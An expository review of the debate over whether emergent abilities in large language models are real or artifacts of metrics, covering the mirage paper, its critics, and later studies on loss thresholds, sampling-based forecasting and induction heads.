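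Miranda advised people to know which metric they care about and then look for others that are close to it but less sharp. He did not tell them to abandon accuracy. Wei's view was similar. He wrote that a smooth substitute would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict the score that matters, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

In Wei's sketch of such a forecast, a researcher would measure both loss and accuracy in a set of small models, extrapolate the loss to a large model, and convert the predicted loss into an accuracy. Emergence makes the conversion difficult, because if every small model scores zero, there are no data from which to learn how loss maps onto accuracy. The researcher must then either trust a formula such as p^L or use a test large enough to detect the small models' rare successes. Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed both remedies,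 but neither they nor Wei had tried the whole procedure when he wrote.

Wei also pointed to the cross-entropy loss curves in the 2022 paper, one of which has a large kink on a task about the phonetic alphabet. A scoring threshold cannot have caused the kink, because cross-entropy is continuous in the probabilities.

### Axes, gaps and U-shaped curves

Some critics attributed the apparent jumps to the graphs, because researchers usually plot model size on a logarithmic scale and changing the scale can make a curve look sharper or gentler. Wei replotted one example on a linear scale and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also defended the logarithmic scale as practical, because developers increase model size by multiples. The three PaLM models, for example, have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

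Wei then considered putting performance on a logarithmic scale as well. He recommended plotting the error rate, because accuracy is often zero and zero has no logarithm, and reported that the curve kept its shape. In the worked example of five-token answers, however, the two smallest models get 0.03 and 1.8 percent of answers right. Their error rates, 99.97 and 98.2 percent, look almost the same on any scale, but their accuracies differ more than fiftyfold, so a logarithmic plot of accuracy would show steady progress. Wei's zeros arise partly because the tests were small, as the larger GPT-3 tests had shown.

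Another objection was that the jumps would disappear if developers trained models of more intermediate sizes, since a model with 1,000,001 parameters is unlikely to score 90 percent on a task where one with 1,000,000 parameters scores 50 percent. Wei thought this was reasonable in theory, but replied that the curve would still be flat below some size and rise above it, and that nobody could predict the rise from the flat part. He noted that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with about a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviors were unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

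He did accept one refinement from Tal Linzen, a linguist and computer scientist, who had suggested that the definition should specify a minimum model size. Any model with one or two parameters performs at random, so nearly every ability is absent at some small size and present at some larger one. Without a minimum, "emergent" covers almost everything a large model can do.

Wei's best examples were tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. The mirage paper's formula cannot produce such a curve. It assumes that all questions share one per-token probability p, so the score p^L falls only when p falls, and a metric linear in p would also show the dip. A U-shaped curve can still be smooth, so it does not prove a sudden change. But simple extrapolation fails on it, because nobody who had only the falling half would forecast the recovery.

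His other popular example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. This gives worse results than answering directly in small models, but much better results in large ones, so the two methods' performance curves cross as models grow. Even if both curves are gradual, the method a sensible user would pick changes at the crossing, which is a real qualitative difference.

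Miranda told AIhub that even a one-token answer should produce sharp jumps, because accuracy is then the exponential of minus the loss. In the worked example, though, one-token accuracy climbs steadily from 20 to 90 percent over four tenfold increases in model size, so an exponential alone is not enough to produce a sharp jump. The flat start before a jump comes from multiplying several probabilities, or from models so small that they rarely get even one token right.

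### Does a smooth curve give any warning?

A user of LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI, posted the first version of the abstract and gave two reasons to care about it. The first was that if abilities are predictable, people can forecast dangerous ones. The second was that the result was some evidence against the idea that understanding arrives all at once, which the user took to be a main intuition behind "foom", an extremely fast rise from weak to overwhelmingly powerful AI.

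An early commenter in the LessWrong thread granted that smooth metrics might exist but asked what use they were. The commenter did not know at what perplexity a model could rewrite a codebase on its own, develop a new pathogen or improve its own training. The commenter also quoted an older imaginary dialogue by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a forecaster shows off a straight line of falling loss. The forecaster can only offer to extend the line when asked when models will be able to hack computers, which ability will come next or how much money the next improvement will earn.

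Branwen guessed that the overall loss curve is smooth because it might be the sum of hundreds or thousands of S-shaped curves, one for each thing a model learns. If 1,000 skills each appeared abruptly, at model sizes spread evenly along the axis, the total loss would fall in tiny, regular steps, and nobody could tell from it which skill would appear next. This is a serious objection to drawing conclusions about particular abilities from general loss. It is a weaker objection to the rescoring experiments, in which Schaeffer and colleagues measured progress on one task at a time.

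The original poster defended the result by comparing two hypothetical warnings: that models will suddenly learn to hack computers when training reaches 10²⁸ operations, and that they will suddenly learn it at some point nobody can predict. The poster considered both alarming but the second much worse, because people who know the threshold can prepare for it. On this view, unpredictability matters more than sharpness, and a smooth metric is valuable if it lets people predict the threshold.

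Critics replied that nobody had shown this, since anyone can straighten a rising curve after the fact. If three models score 1, 2 and 80 percent, a new scale that assigns those scores the values 1, 2 and 3 gives a perfect line, but that line does not help predict a fourth model's score. One commenter found the jumps impressive because researchers had picked accuracy before seeing the results, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues picked edit distance afterwards and used a different metric for each kind of task.

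The charge is only partly fair. The Brier score dates from 1950, and the BIG-Bench team had included it among their own metrics, so Schaeffer and colleagues did not design it to flatten LaMDA's curves. They did adapt token edit distance from an older measure for characters, but it follows from the formula for wrong tokens, not from the shape of the GPT-3 results. Still, choosing a principled metric after the fact is not the same as forecasting with it, and the critics were right that the paper contained no forecast.

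The poster predicted that researchers who kept using the same two measures would continue to find gradual progress on most benchmarks. About two and a half years later, a commenter returned to the thread to ask what the new metrics had successfully predicted. That question set a different test, because gradual curves on every future benchmark would confirm the poster's prediction without showing when a useful ability would arrive.

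Other readers had mixed reactions. One agreed that many claims of emergence were overrated and that researchers can manipulate metrics, but called the title and abstract "overclaiming clickbait", arguing that small models can't do chain-of-thought reasoning or learn from examples in a prompt. Miranda told AIhub that he hoped the work would make people more skeptical of overclaimed results.

One commenter took a more practical view and saw the paper as hopeful for those who want to detect deception and other dangerous abilities. Such abilities may be all or nothing, since an AI that can design only 90 percent of a pathogen is harmless, unlike one that can design all of it. But evaluators could look for continuous measures that rise earlier, use bigger tests and train more models at the large sizes. The commenter rated the paper as very weak evidence against discontinuous understanding. That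 seems right, since the experiments concern the scoring of sums and multiple-choice questions, though they do undermine the inference from a flat score to a lack of progress.

### The workshop, the conference and the prize

In July 2023 the team presented a poster at a workshop on deployable generative AI at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Schaeffer and colleagues had reported "strong supporting evidence" in the April abstract and suggested that existing claims of emergence were created by the researcher's analyses. In the workshop abstract they wrote only of "evidence" and presented the work as a lesson in how hard it is to evaluate generative models accurately. They also wrote of "evidence" in the NeurIPS abstract, but restored the larger suggestion that emergence may not be a fundamental property of scaling.

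One claim, however, became stronger. The April abstract said that researchers can choose a metric that leads them to infer an emergent ability, or one that does not. The later abstracts say that the abilities appear *because of* the choice of metric. This is harder to establish because it requires ruling out other causes, whereas rescoring is enough for the April claim.

NeurIPS received a record 13,330 submissions (NeurIPS, 2023) and accepted 3,540, or 27 percent. It chose only 77 papers for talks, including the mirage paper. On 11 December the conference announced that the mirage paper was also one of two outstanding papers in the main track. The other, by Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski, showed that training a model once, instead of hundreds of times, is enough to check whether it leaks its training data. Schaeffer and Koyejo were also among the many co-authors of the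 paper that won the benchmark prize that day.

In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023) thanked the six judges of the main track: Mengdi Wang, Isabel Valera, Ricardo Silva, Ludwig Schmidt, Yoav Artzi and Chelsea Finn. Finn also co-authored one of the two runners-up, a paper on a method for training models on human preferences. The organizers wrote that the process had taken conflicts of interest into account, but did not explain how.

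The NeurIPS award announcement gives only titles, authors, times and abstracts, without explaining why the committee chose the winners. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee admired the paper's simple mathematics, its experiments, its warning about measurement or its challenge to a fashionable idea. An attendee who wrote up the conference for Amii, a Canadian AI institute, named the paper as a favorite under the theme of "rethinking common narratives", which suggests part of its appeal, though only to one visitor.

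Six established researchers ranked the paper above almost everything else at the conference, after it had passed ordinary peer review. Their decision did not show that most reported emergent abilities are artifacts, because PaLM's answers, which were needed to check that, were still private. The committee also chose the paper less than eight months after the preprint, before other researchers had had much time to test the explanation. NeurIPS has a separate award for work that has lasted, which in 2023 went to a 2013 paper with more than 40,000 citations.

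News of the award tended to spread the broader claim. The Decoder's *NeurIPS 2023* (2023) reported that the team considered the emergent abilities found so far a mirage. It left out the word "some", on which the paper's limitations section depends.

### Barak's hurdle

Eleven days after the announcement, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who had co-written the other runner-up, replied in a post on the blog Windows on Theory, *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). He called the mirage paper beautiful but wrote that it does not show that all emergent abilities are a mirage.

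Barak compared a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero and then rises quickly. So far he agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues that the same progress can look smooth and predictable or sudden, depending on the metric.

Barak disagrees with Schaeffer and colleagues about where the hurdle comes from. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a model to get a series of steps right, and one mistake can make the later steps wrong. The chance of complete success is then the product of the chances of getting each step right, as in the mirage paper's formula for exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues treat this multiplication as something an evaluator does to the results, but Barak sees it as often a property of the task, in which case scoring the steps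 separately would not measure whether the model can do the job.

Suppose a proof or a computer program has 50 steps, each of which must be right. If the steps are independent, a model that gets 90 percent of them right completes 0.5 percent of its attempts. At 95 percent it completes 8 percent, and at 99 percent it completes 61 percent. Tracking the success rate per step would give a forecaster some warning, but the forecast would have to be very accurate. If the next model's rate is predicted to be 98 percent, give or take one point, its chance of completing the task ranges from 22 to 61 percent.

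That calculation requires knowing the steps. Barak's central objection was that people often do not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it. Addition is a convenient case because its answer is already divided into digits. When tasks lack such divisions, he argued, a developer might predict a new model's loss precisely and still not know which of them it could solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

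Barak gave an example from his own research, in which he and five colleagues trained networks to compute parity, that is, whether the number of ones among certain hidden positions in a string is odd or even. Both the error and the loss dropped abruptly, but progress looked more gradual in the networks' internal weights on the relevant positions. The researchers could find this smoother measure only because they knew which positions mattered. The example supports Schaeffer and colleagues' suspicion that something gradual underlies a jump, as well as Barak's doubt that an outsider could have tracked it in time.

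Both sides accept that small improvements can multiply into a large one, so their disagreement is narrower than the word "mirage" suggests. They differ on whether anyone can measure the small improvements before the large one appears, which may well be possible for arithmetic and impossible for many other tasks.

### Early 2024

People soon cited the paper in debates about AI catastrophe. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, cited it and its award in a 2024 letter, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. He compared harsh metrics to a ten-digit combination lock, which opens only when every digit is correct. He expected an AI's ability to deceive people to grow gradually too, and was confident that developers who kept testing their systems would have plenty of time to spot problems.

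The lock example also works as an argument against Ng. A thief needs all ten digits. Two successive models that get 70 and 90 percent of the digits right would open the lock 3 and 35 percent of the time, and the owner cares about how often it opens. An ability that grows gradually with model size can also jump from one release to the next. OpenAI went from 13 to 175 billion parameters in a single step within the GPT-3 family, and a developer who moves that far at once may skip the whole gradual part of the curve. Ng made his confidence conditional on continued monitoring, but the monitors would need a continuous measure of deception, which neither he nor the mirage paper supplied.

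Koyejo was more measured than the headlines. In February he discussed the paper on TWIML's podcast episode *Are Emergent Behaviors in LLMs an Illusion?* (2024), whose notes linked to Wei's post as the argument for emergence. In Quanta's article on the dispute, which also ran in March as Nautilus' *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), he attributed strong claims of emergence as much to researchers' choice of measurement as to the models' behavior. He thus treated the models' behavior as part of the cause, which Schaeffer's "only" had not done. The article was less careful, describing GPT-3 as suddenly able to add at 13 billion parameters, although that version had got only 8 percent of three-digit additions right in its original evaluation.

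Tianshi Li of Northeastern University, one of the outside scientists the journalists consulted, objected that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. Schaeffer and colleagues do name nonlinear and discontinuous metrics as the likely ones, but her objection about timing is fair. Their formula gives a threshold only after someone has measured how the per-token error rate falls on the task, and they had not shown that measurements from small models are enough.

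Xia Hu of Rice University expected that measurement would not explain the jumps in future models, even if it explains those in current ones, because larger models will use knowledge from other tasks and other models. He offered no evidence for this in the article, and using such knowledge could just as easily produce steady gains.

Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, praised how the paper separates a multistep task into its components, but said in Nautilus that "this is not the full story". In his reading of the literature, discontinuities remain even when a task has a single step or the metric is continuous. If he is right, neither multiplication across steps nor a threshold in the scoring can explain those cases.

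## Jumps that remain under continuous metrics, 2023 to 2026

Testing Tamkin's claim requires rescoring models with a continuous metric, or measuring exact match finely enough to catch small models' rare successes, to see whether the jump remains. One group had published such a test before he spoke, and two more did later in 2024. Each test produced a result that the mirage paper's explanation does not account for, but the three results differed.

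*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, cites two of these studies as evidence of "sharp transitions" in continuous measures. "Sharp" can cover three claims. A curve is *steep* if performance rises a lot over a small increase in scale. It has a *threshold* if performance does not improve at all until some point. It is *unforecastable* if nobody could have predicted the rise from weaker models.

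A curve can have one of these properties without the others. The mirage paper's formula for exact match gives a steep curve with no threshold, since the score is above zero at every model size, and a forecaster with accurate measurements could extrapolate it. A score that stays at chance and then climbs gently has a threshold without being steep. The threshold may still be predictable if some other quantity indicates when a model will reach it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets the mirage argument as mainly about prediction. On this reading, if people call an ability emergent because it is unpredictable, a metric that makes it predictable removes the reason for the name.

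### A threshold in the training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University plotted test scores against pretraining loss rather than model size. Pretraining loss is the average cross-entropy loss on the training text. Model size is an imperfect guide to ability. For example, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU exam because it was trained on more text that was better filtered.

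They trained three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested each about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same mix of text, the same tokenizer and the same basic design, so their losses are comparable.

On the 12 tests they used, models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they had reached that loss by being large or by training for longer. On eight tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On these, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, when scores began to rise.

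Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability that a model gives to the correct option. The threshold remained under both. The probability is the better evidence because a model that ignores the question can't raise it by becoming less overconfident. The correct answers on these exams are spread evenly over the four letters, so such a model gives the correct option an average probability of 25 percent, however confident it is.

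Spreading probability more evenly across the answer options can improve a model's Brier score, and this may have happened with LaMDA. Du and colleagues saw the Brier score improve before the loss fell to 2.2, but they discounted that improvement. They treated 0.75, the score of a model that always gives each option 25 percent, as the chance level and counted only scores below it as real progress.

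That rule is too strict. A model that puts all its probability on one option and is right 40 percent of the time has a Brier score of 1.2, which is worse than 0.75, although its accuracy is clearly above the 25 percent expected from chance. Its average probability for the correct option would be 40 percent, which would show that it beats chance. The case for a threshold on MMLU and C-Eval therefore depends mostly on the Brier score.

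The same problem weakens Du and colleagues' reanalysis of the mirage paper. LaMDA's jumps on four BIG-Bench tasks had disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues guessed that the published scores had been divided by the number of options, which would put chance at 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat chance, which they took as support for emergence. But the smaller models could have been learning and still failed to beat chance because they were too confident. Neither the smooth curves nor the chance line that Du and colleagues drew across them shows whether those models were getting better at choosing answers.

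They found a threshold on the two exams, but the rise past it is not very steep. They write that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is below 2.2.

### How much the loss threshold proves

A defender of the mirage paper could reply that the continuous rescoring covered only the two exams. GSM8K problems take several steps, and Du and colleagues gave credit only for an exactly correct final answer, so the mirage formula predicts GSM8K's flat start. The four tests are also less independent than they look, because one set of math problems is a machine translation of the other, proofread by humans.

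A score described as "at chance" is at chance only to within the test's error, so very slow improvement would look the same as none. The standard error of an accuracy near 25 percent is about 0.4 points on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and about 1.2 points on C-Eval, which has 1,346.

Another possible reply is that the jump comes from the multiple-choice format. As *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains, a model taking a lettered test has to find the right answer and then connect it to the right letter. An earlier study, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), compared this second skill, called symbol binding, across models and suggested that training on computer code improves it. A model's knowledge of law or chemistry might therefore grow steadily while its exam score stays flat until it learns to use the letters. The jump would then reflect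 a real threshold in test-taking skill. But scores on RACE, a reading test with similar multiple-choice prompts, improved from the start, which counts against this explanation. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to MMLU's harder questions, though their experiment does not separate difficulty from format on MMLU itself.

The most important reply is that a threshold in loss may be predictable. Du and colleagues write the score, adjusted so that guessing gives zero, as

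score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the loss, η is the threshold and f rises as L falls. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss follows a scaling law in the number of parameters N:

L = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Setting L equal to η gives the model size at which the ability should appear:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

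A developer who knows η can fit the loss on small models and calculate this size in advance. Du and colleagues likewise write, in their remarks on broader impact, that their results, combined with scaling laws, make it possible to predict the compute needed for a given performance. But they say in the abstract that nobody can predict emergent abilities merely by extrapolating the performance of models with higher loss.

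The two statements are compatible. Once someone has trained a model past the threshold, η, others using the same training text can work out when theirs will reach it. For an ability that no model has yet shown, η is unknown and can't be estimated from a flat score. Small errors in η also matter, since moving it from 2.2 to 2.1 raises the required model size by 84 percent, assuming the exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law and no floor under the loss.

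The loss threshold of 2.2 is specific to one mixture of training text and one tokenizer. Du and colleagues found that loss also tracked performance in LLaMA and in Pythia, a family of open models, but they could not look for the threshold in either, because the largest Pythia model did not beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K and Meta had not released LLaMA's intermediate versions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes later work in which loss still tracked capability across different model designs and even different tokenizers, as long as the training data stayed the same. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), most networks trained on an artificial recall task acquired one ability at nearly the same loss, about 0.065, despite differing in size. The smallest network acquired it at a loss about 0.02 higher.

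The threshold also depends on how people test the model. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) used versions saved during the training of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Extra training on a task moved the point of emergence to weaker models. After training on all the available data for CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment, even the weakest version was past that point.

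### Sampling until a model succeeds

Researchers can read a model's probabilities directly on multiple-choice tests, but guessing works a quarter of the time. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, studied tasks with written answers, on which guessing almost never works. They agreed with Schaeffer and colleagues that coarse tests hide small models' progress. But like Wei, they wanted to keep exact match because people care about that score.

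Hu and colleagues' method, PassUntil, collects a model's randomly sampled answers to a question until the model has succeeded r times, where r is 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r / K. The resolution therefore depends on the number of attempts per question as well as the number of questions. They capped attempts at 100,000 per question on most tasks. A model that succeeds once in 5,000 attempts gets a score of around 0.0002 instead of zero.

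The resolution is "infinite" only with unlimited computing time. Stopping at the first success also makes the estimate too high on average. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the average value of 1 / K is about nine times that. The tiny scores are therefore better evidence that small models sometimes succeed than of how often they do.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, each with seven sizes from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. One series learned from computer code and the other from code and ordinary text. They assumed the same kind of formula as the mirage paper, with c and α now both positive:

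success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

log(−log success rate) = log c − α log N

They fitted the formula to the six smaller models in each series and used it to forecast the results of the largest. The forecasts were best when they fitted each question separately and, for questions too hard for the small models, also used the loss on the correct answers.

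| Test | Forecast for the 2.4-billion model | Actual score | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems, code series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Programming problems, mixed series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about dates, mixed series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming films from emoji, mixed series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

Hu and colleagues' result supports the mirage paper, because even very small models improved steadily on the emoji task, a standard example of breakthrough performance in BIG-Bench. It also partly answers the critics' complaint that nobody had forecast anything, since they predicted the success rate itself rather than a smoother substitute.

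Still, the abstract reports only the smallest of the four errors, and the forecasts did not extrapolate far. The largest model is 1.6 times the size of the next largest, and it solved only 6 percent of the programming problems. None of the forecasts spanned a jump from failure to competence.

### Improvement that speeds up

Hu and colleagues then tested models on eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model must infer an odd rule from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of the eight, the line was expected to be straight but bent downward as models grew, which means improvement was speeding up. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so there was too little data to judge.

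Under the standard law, each doubling of model size divides the negative logarithm of the success rate by the same factor. Hu and colleagues call it *accelerated emergence* when this factor grows with each doubling. Suppose four models, each twice the size of the one before, have negative logarithms of 8, 6, 3 and 0.75. Their success rates are 0.03, 0.25, 5 and 47 percent. Assuming a constant factor based on the first two models, one would forecast 1.1 percent for the third and 3.4 percent for the fourth.

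Such a curve is steep and hard to forecast, but it has no threshold because performance improves at every size. Du and colleagues found nearly the opposite on the exams they used.

Scoring whole answers can't produce the bend, because a longer answer shifts the mirage paper's curve without changing its shape. Having several steps in a task can't produce it either. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the standard law at its own rate, progress on the whole task slows as models grow, because the easy steps improve quickly at first and the slowest step then limits further progress.

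Averaging over questions can produce a bend, though. Suppose a test has one easy question and 19 hard ones, and every question follows the standard law exactly. For the first model, the total loss on the answer is 1 for the easy question and 10 for each hard one, and both losses halve with each larger model. The average success rates of four successive models are then 1.8, 3.7, 11.7 and 31.6 percent. A standard law fitted to the first two rates would give about 6.5 and 10.4 percent for the third and fourth models. The average rises faster than this law predicts because it depends almost entirely on the easy question until the hard ones begin to contribute.

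Hu and colleagues fitted only averages for these eight tasks, each with 20 questions. They reasoned that questions written to test a single skill might not differ much in difficulty. If they do differ much, acceleration could appear without any change in how models learn.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a large network may contain several "circuits", parts that can each solve the task. If the best circuit determines the result and each follows its own straight line, the combined line bends where a faster-improving circuit overtakes a slower one. A curve with two circuits fitted the data better than the standard law, but it also has more adjustable constants, and they called their test superficial. They fitted the accelerating curves after seeing all the scores and did not try to forecast them.

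If they are right about circuits, the problem for safety is serious. Even with enough samples to measure small models' success rates perfectly, a forecaster could fit a good curve to them and still be wrong about a larger model, because the circuit that will matter at the larger size contributes almost nothing yet.

### Easy and hard questions moving in opposite directions

In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) of National Taiwan University examined the results behind average scores. They tested 56 open models from many families, including LLaMA, Pythia and Qwen, on six multiple-choice tasks known for abrupt improvement, and compared the models by the total computation used in training.

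Their main score is −(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct option as a share of the probability given to all the listed options. It resembles a Brier score but ignores how a model divides the rest among the wrong options. They also tried it with the raw probability, which includes whatever the model would have put on words that are not among the options. The results on three tasks show how much depends on that detail:

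| Task | Accuracy | Share of the listed options | Raw probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Abrupt | Abrupt | Abrupt |
| Arithmetic | Abrupt | Abrupt | No sharp rise |
| Questions in Persian | Abrupt | Gradual | No sharp rise |

A continuous metric can remove the jump on two of the three tasks, as the mirage paper would predict, but neither continuous metric removes it on MMLU. The MMLU result agrees with the threshold that Du and colleagues found on the same exam using different models and a different horizontal axis.

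A smoother score can be less useful. Raw probability rose more steadily with computation but was less closely related to accuracy, especially on the Persian questions. On the hardest questions in that task and in arithmetic, the models gave almost no probability to any listed option, so the score did not show whether a model was guessing or preferred a wrong answer. Wu and Lo also tried token edit distance, the mirage paper's metric for arithmetic, on a word-unscrambling task. It improved steadily at first, then leveled off, and was a poor guide to exact match.

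To explain the flat part of the curves, Wu and Lo sorted the questions by how well the models below the jump had done on them. On the easiest questions, performance rose with scale, then fell, then rose again. On the hardest, it fell and later recovered. While one group improved, the other got worse, so the average stayed flat. The average began to climb at about the point where performance on the easiest questions began its second rise. Wu and Lo did not see this pattern on three tasks without an abrupt rise.

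They suggest that hard questions contain a distraction. One such question is where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat "doesn't flow from". Small models gave the correct option an average probability of 18 percent and preferred an option that would be right without the "doesn't". A model has to improve enough to be misled by the distraction before it can learn to avoid it.

The cancellation explains less than it seems to, because whenever an average is flat, any questions that improve must be balanced by others that get worse. Wu and Lo also sorted the questions using the same models whose scores they then plotted, which exaggerates the difference between the groups. It remains unexplained why easy and hard questions both start improving at about the same scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists mixing easy and hard questions, along with the choice of metric,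 as a possible cause of an apparent threshold. On that view, Wu and Lo found a second kind of artifact, caused by averaging.

They also used the pattern to make forecasts. Using only models below the jump, they fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, extended both, averaged them and converted the result into accuracy. This is close to the procedure Wei had sketched, but with a smooth score instead of the loss. On MMLU, this forecast predicted the rise, while the usual S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy did not.

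This is evidence against the claim that such jumps cannot be forecast, but Wu and Lo did not make their forecasts in advance. They located each jump by eye on the complete curve before deciding which models counted as "below" it, whereas a real forecaster would not know how close the jump was. They also chose polynomials to suit the shapes they had observed, fifth-degree for easy questions and second-degree for hard ones. Higher degrees did worse, and with an earlier cutoff the fifth-degree polynomial failed on MMLU.

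### Later comparisons

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still disagreed about how much of apparent emergence the choice of metric explains. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) says apparent emergence largely disappears under continuous metrics, while *Small-Scale Experiments* says such metrics can reduce irregular scaling but not eliminate it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) accepts that some abrupt improvements become continuous, but describes how general that result is as disputed.

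In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) analyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in the loss only 39 percent of the time. The other 61 percent include tasks on which better models do worse and tasks with no clear trend, so not all of them are jumps. But most cases lacked the smooth, predictable improvement that, according to the mirage paper, the right metric should reveal. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

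*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) gave the defenders an argument too. The mirage formula uses the probability of the correct token, but what often matters is whether that token ranks near the top of the model's list. The paper reports that this ranking also improves along a smooth power law. For tasks that require many tokens in a row to rank among the top few, this produces the same flat start and sudden rise as the mirage formula. Like that formula, the argument assumes that tokens are independent, and it concerns only the steepness of the rise.

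*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports a clearer threshold. The researchers mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested whether models had learned the facts. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size, then quickly passed 60 percent. A larger share of biographies moved the threshold to smaller models. Because the score is accuracy, the result does not rule out gradual improvement that accuracy fails to capture. But it suggests that a threshold can move in an orderly way, which would help a forecaster who knows what is in the training data.

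*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with a phase transition in performance on questions that require combining several facts, but says that its range of models is too narrow for a firm conclusion.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) measures how well an internal signal associated with capitulation, or giving in, can be detected in eight Qwen and Llama models, using a continuous scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Qwen, the score was 0.632 and then 0.617 in models up to 3 billion parameters, and it jumped to 0.778 at 7 billion. In Llama, it rose gradually from 0.569 to 0.655 to 0.710. The paper describes the signal as emerging between 3 and 7 billion parameters because only models with at least 7 billion parameters met its threshold for a usable signal. Because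 Llama's scores rose gradually, the point at which the signal "emerges" there depends on where the researchers set that threshold. The jump in Qwen is a better candidate for a real threshold, but it is based on very few models, and the 14-billion model scored lower than the 7-billion one.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) tested whether people can predict where jumps will occur. The researchers recorded their predictions before scoring several families of models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5. Their prediction that restraint in giving advice would improve sharply between particular model sizes failed in all four commercial families tested. Afterward they looked for jumps elsewhere and reported large ones in emotional calibration in every family, but their figures do not support this. On their measure, which runs from −1 to 1, they counted 0.5 or more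 as large, but the listed steps include 0.371 for GPT-5.4 and 0.049 for Claude.

The failed predictions show that these researchers were wrong about where jumps would come, but do not show that the jumps were impossible to forecast. The researchers compared neighboring products in each family and did not extrapolate a curve from smaller models. Outsiders also could not repeat Du and colleagues' analysis on the commercial models, because it requires the training loss and intermediate versions, which the developers keep private.

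## Sudden changes during training and across random seeds

Schaeffer and colleagues' mirage paper is about sharp and unpredictable change "as a function of model scale". Other researchers have looked for abrupt change within a single training run, or between runs that differ only in their *random seed*, the number that fixes a network's random starting values and usually the order of its training data. This evidence bears on the mirage paper only indirectly, because a network can learn something suddenly halfway through training even if larger networks are no better at it. One advantage over the evidence on scale is that researchers can save a network as often as they like during training, so they don't have to guess what happened between widely spaced points.

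### Induction heads

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An *induction head* continues repeated patterns. If "Dursley" came after "Mrs" earlier in a text, the head makes "Dursley" more likely when "Mrs" appears again. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each token, which token came before. An ordinary one-layer transformer therefore can't form an induction head.

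*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, analyzed 34 transformers during training. The researchers measured how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th, which indicates how well the model uses the earlier text. In models with more than one layer, the difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. This means the probability assigned to the correct token went from less than 1.2 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th to about 1.5 times as high. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in the curve.

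Since the bump is in the loss itself, a scoring threshold can't explain it. The loss is an average over many thousands of tokens. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning arithmetic would barely show on such a curve, so a visible bump suggests a widespread change in behavior. Some predictions got worse, such as the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, because the models now predicted another "Mrs Dursley".

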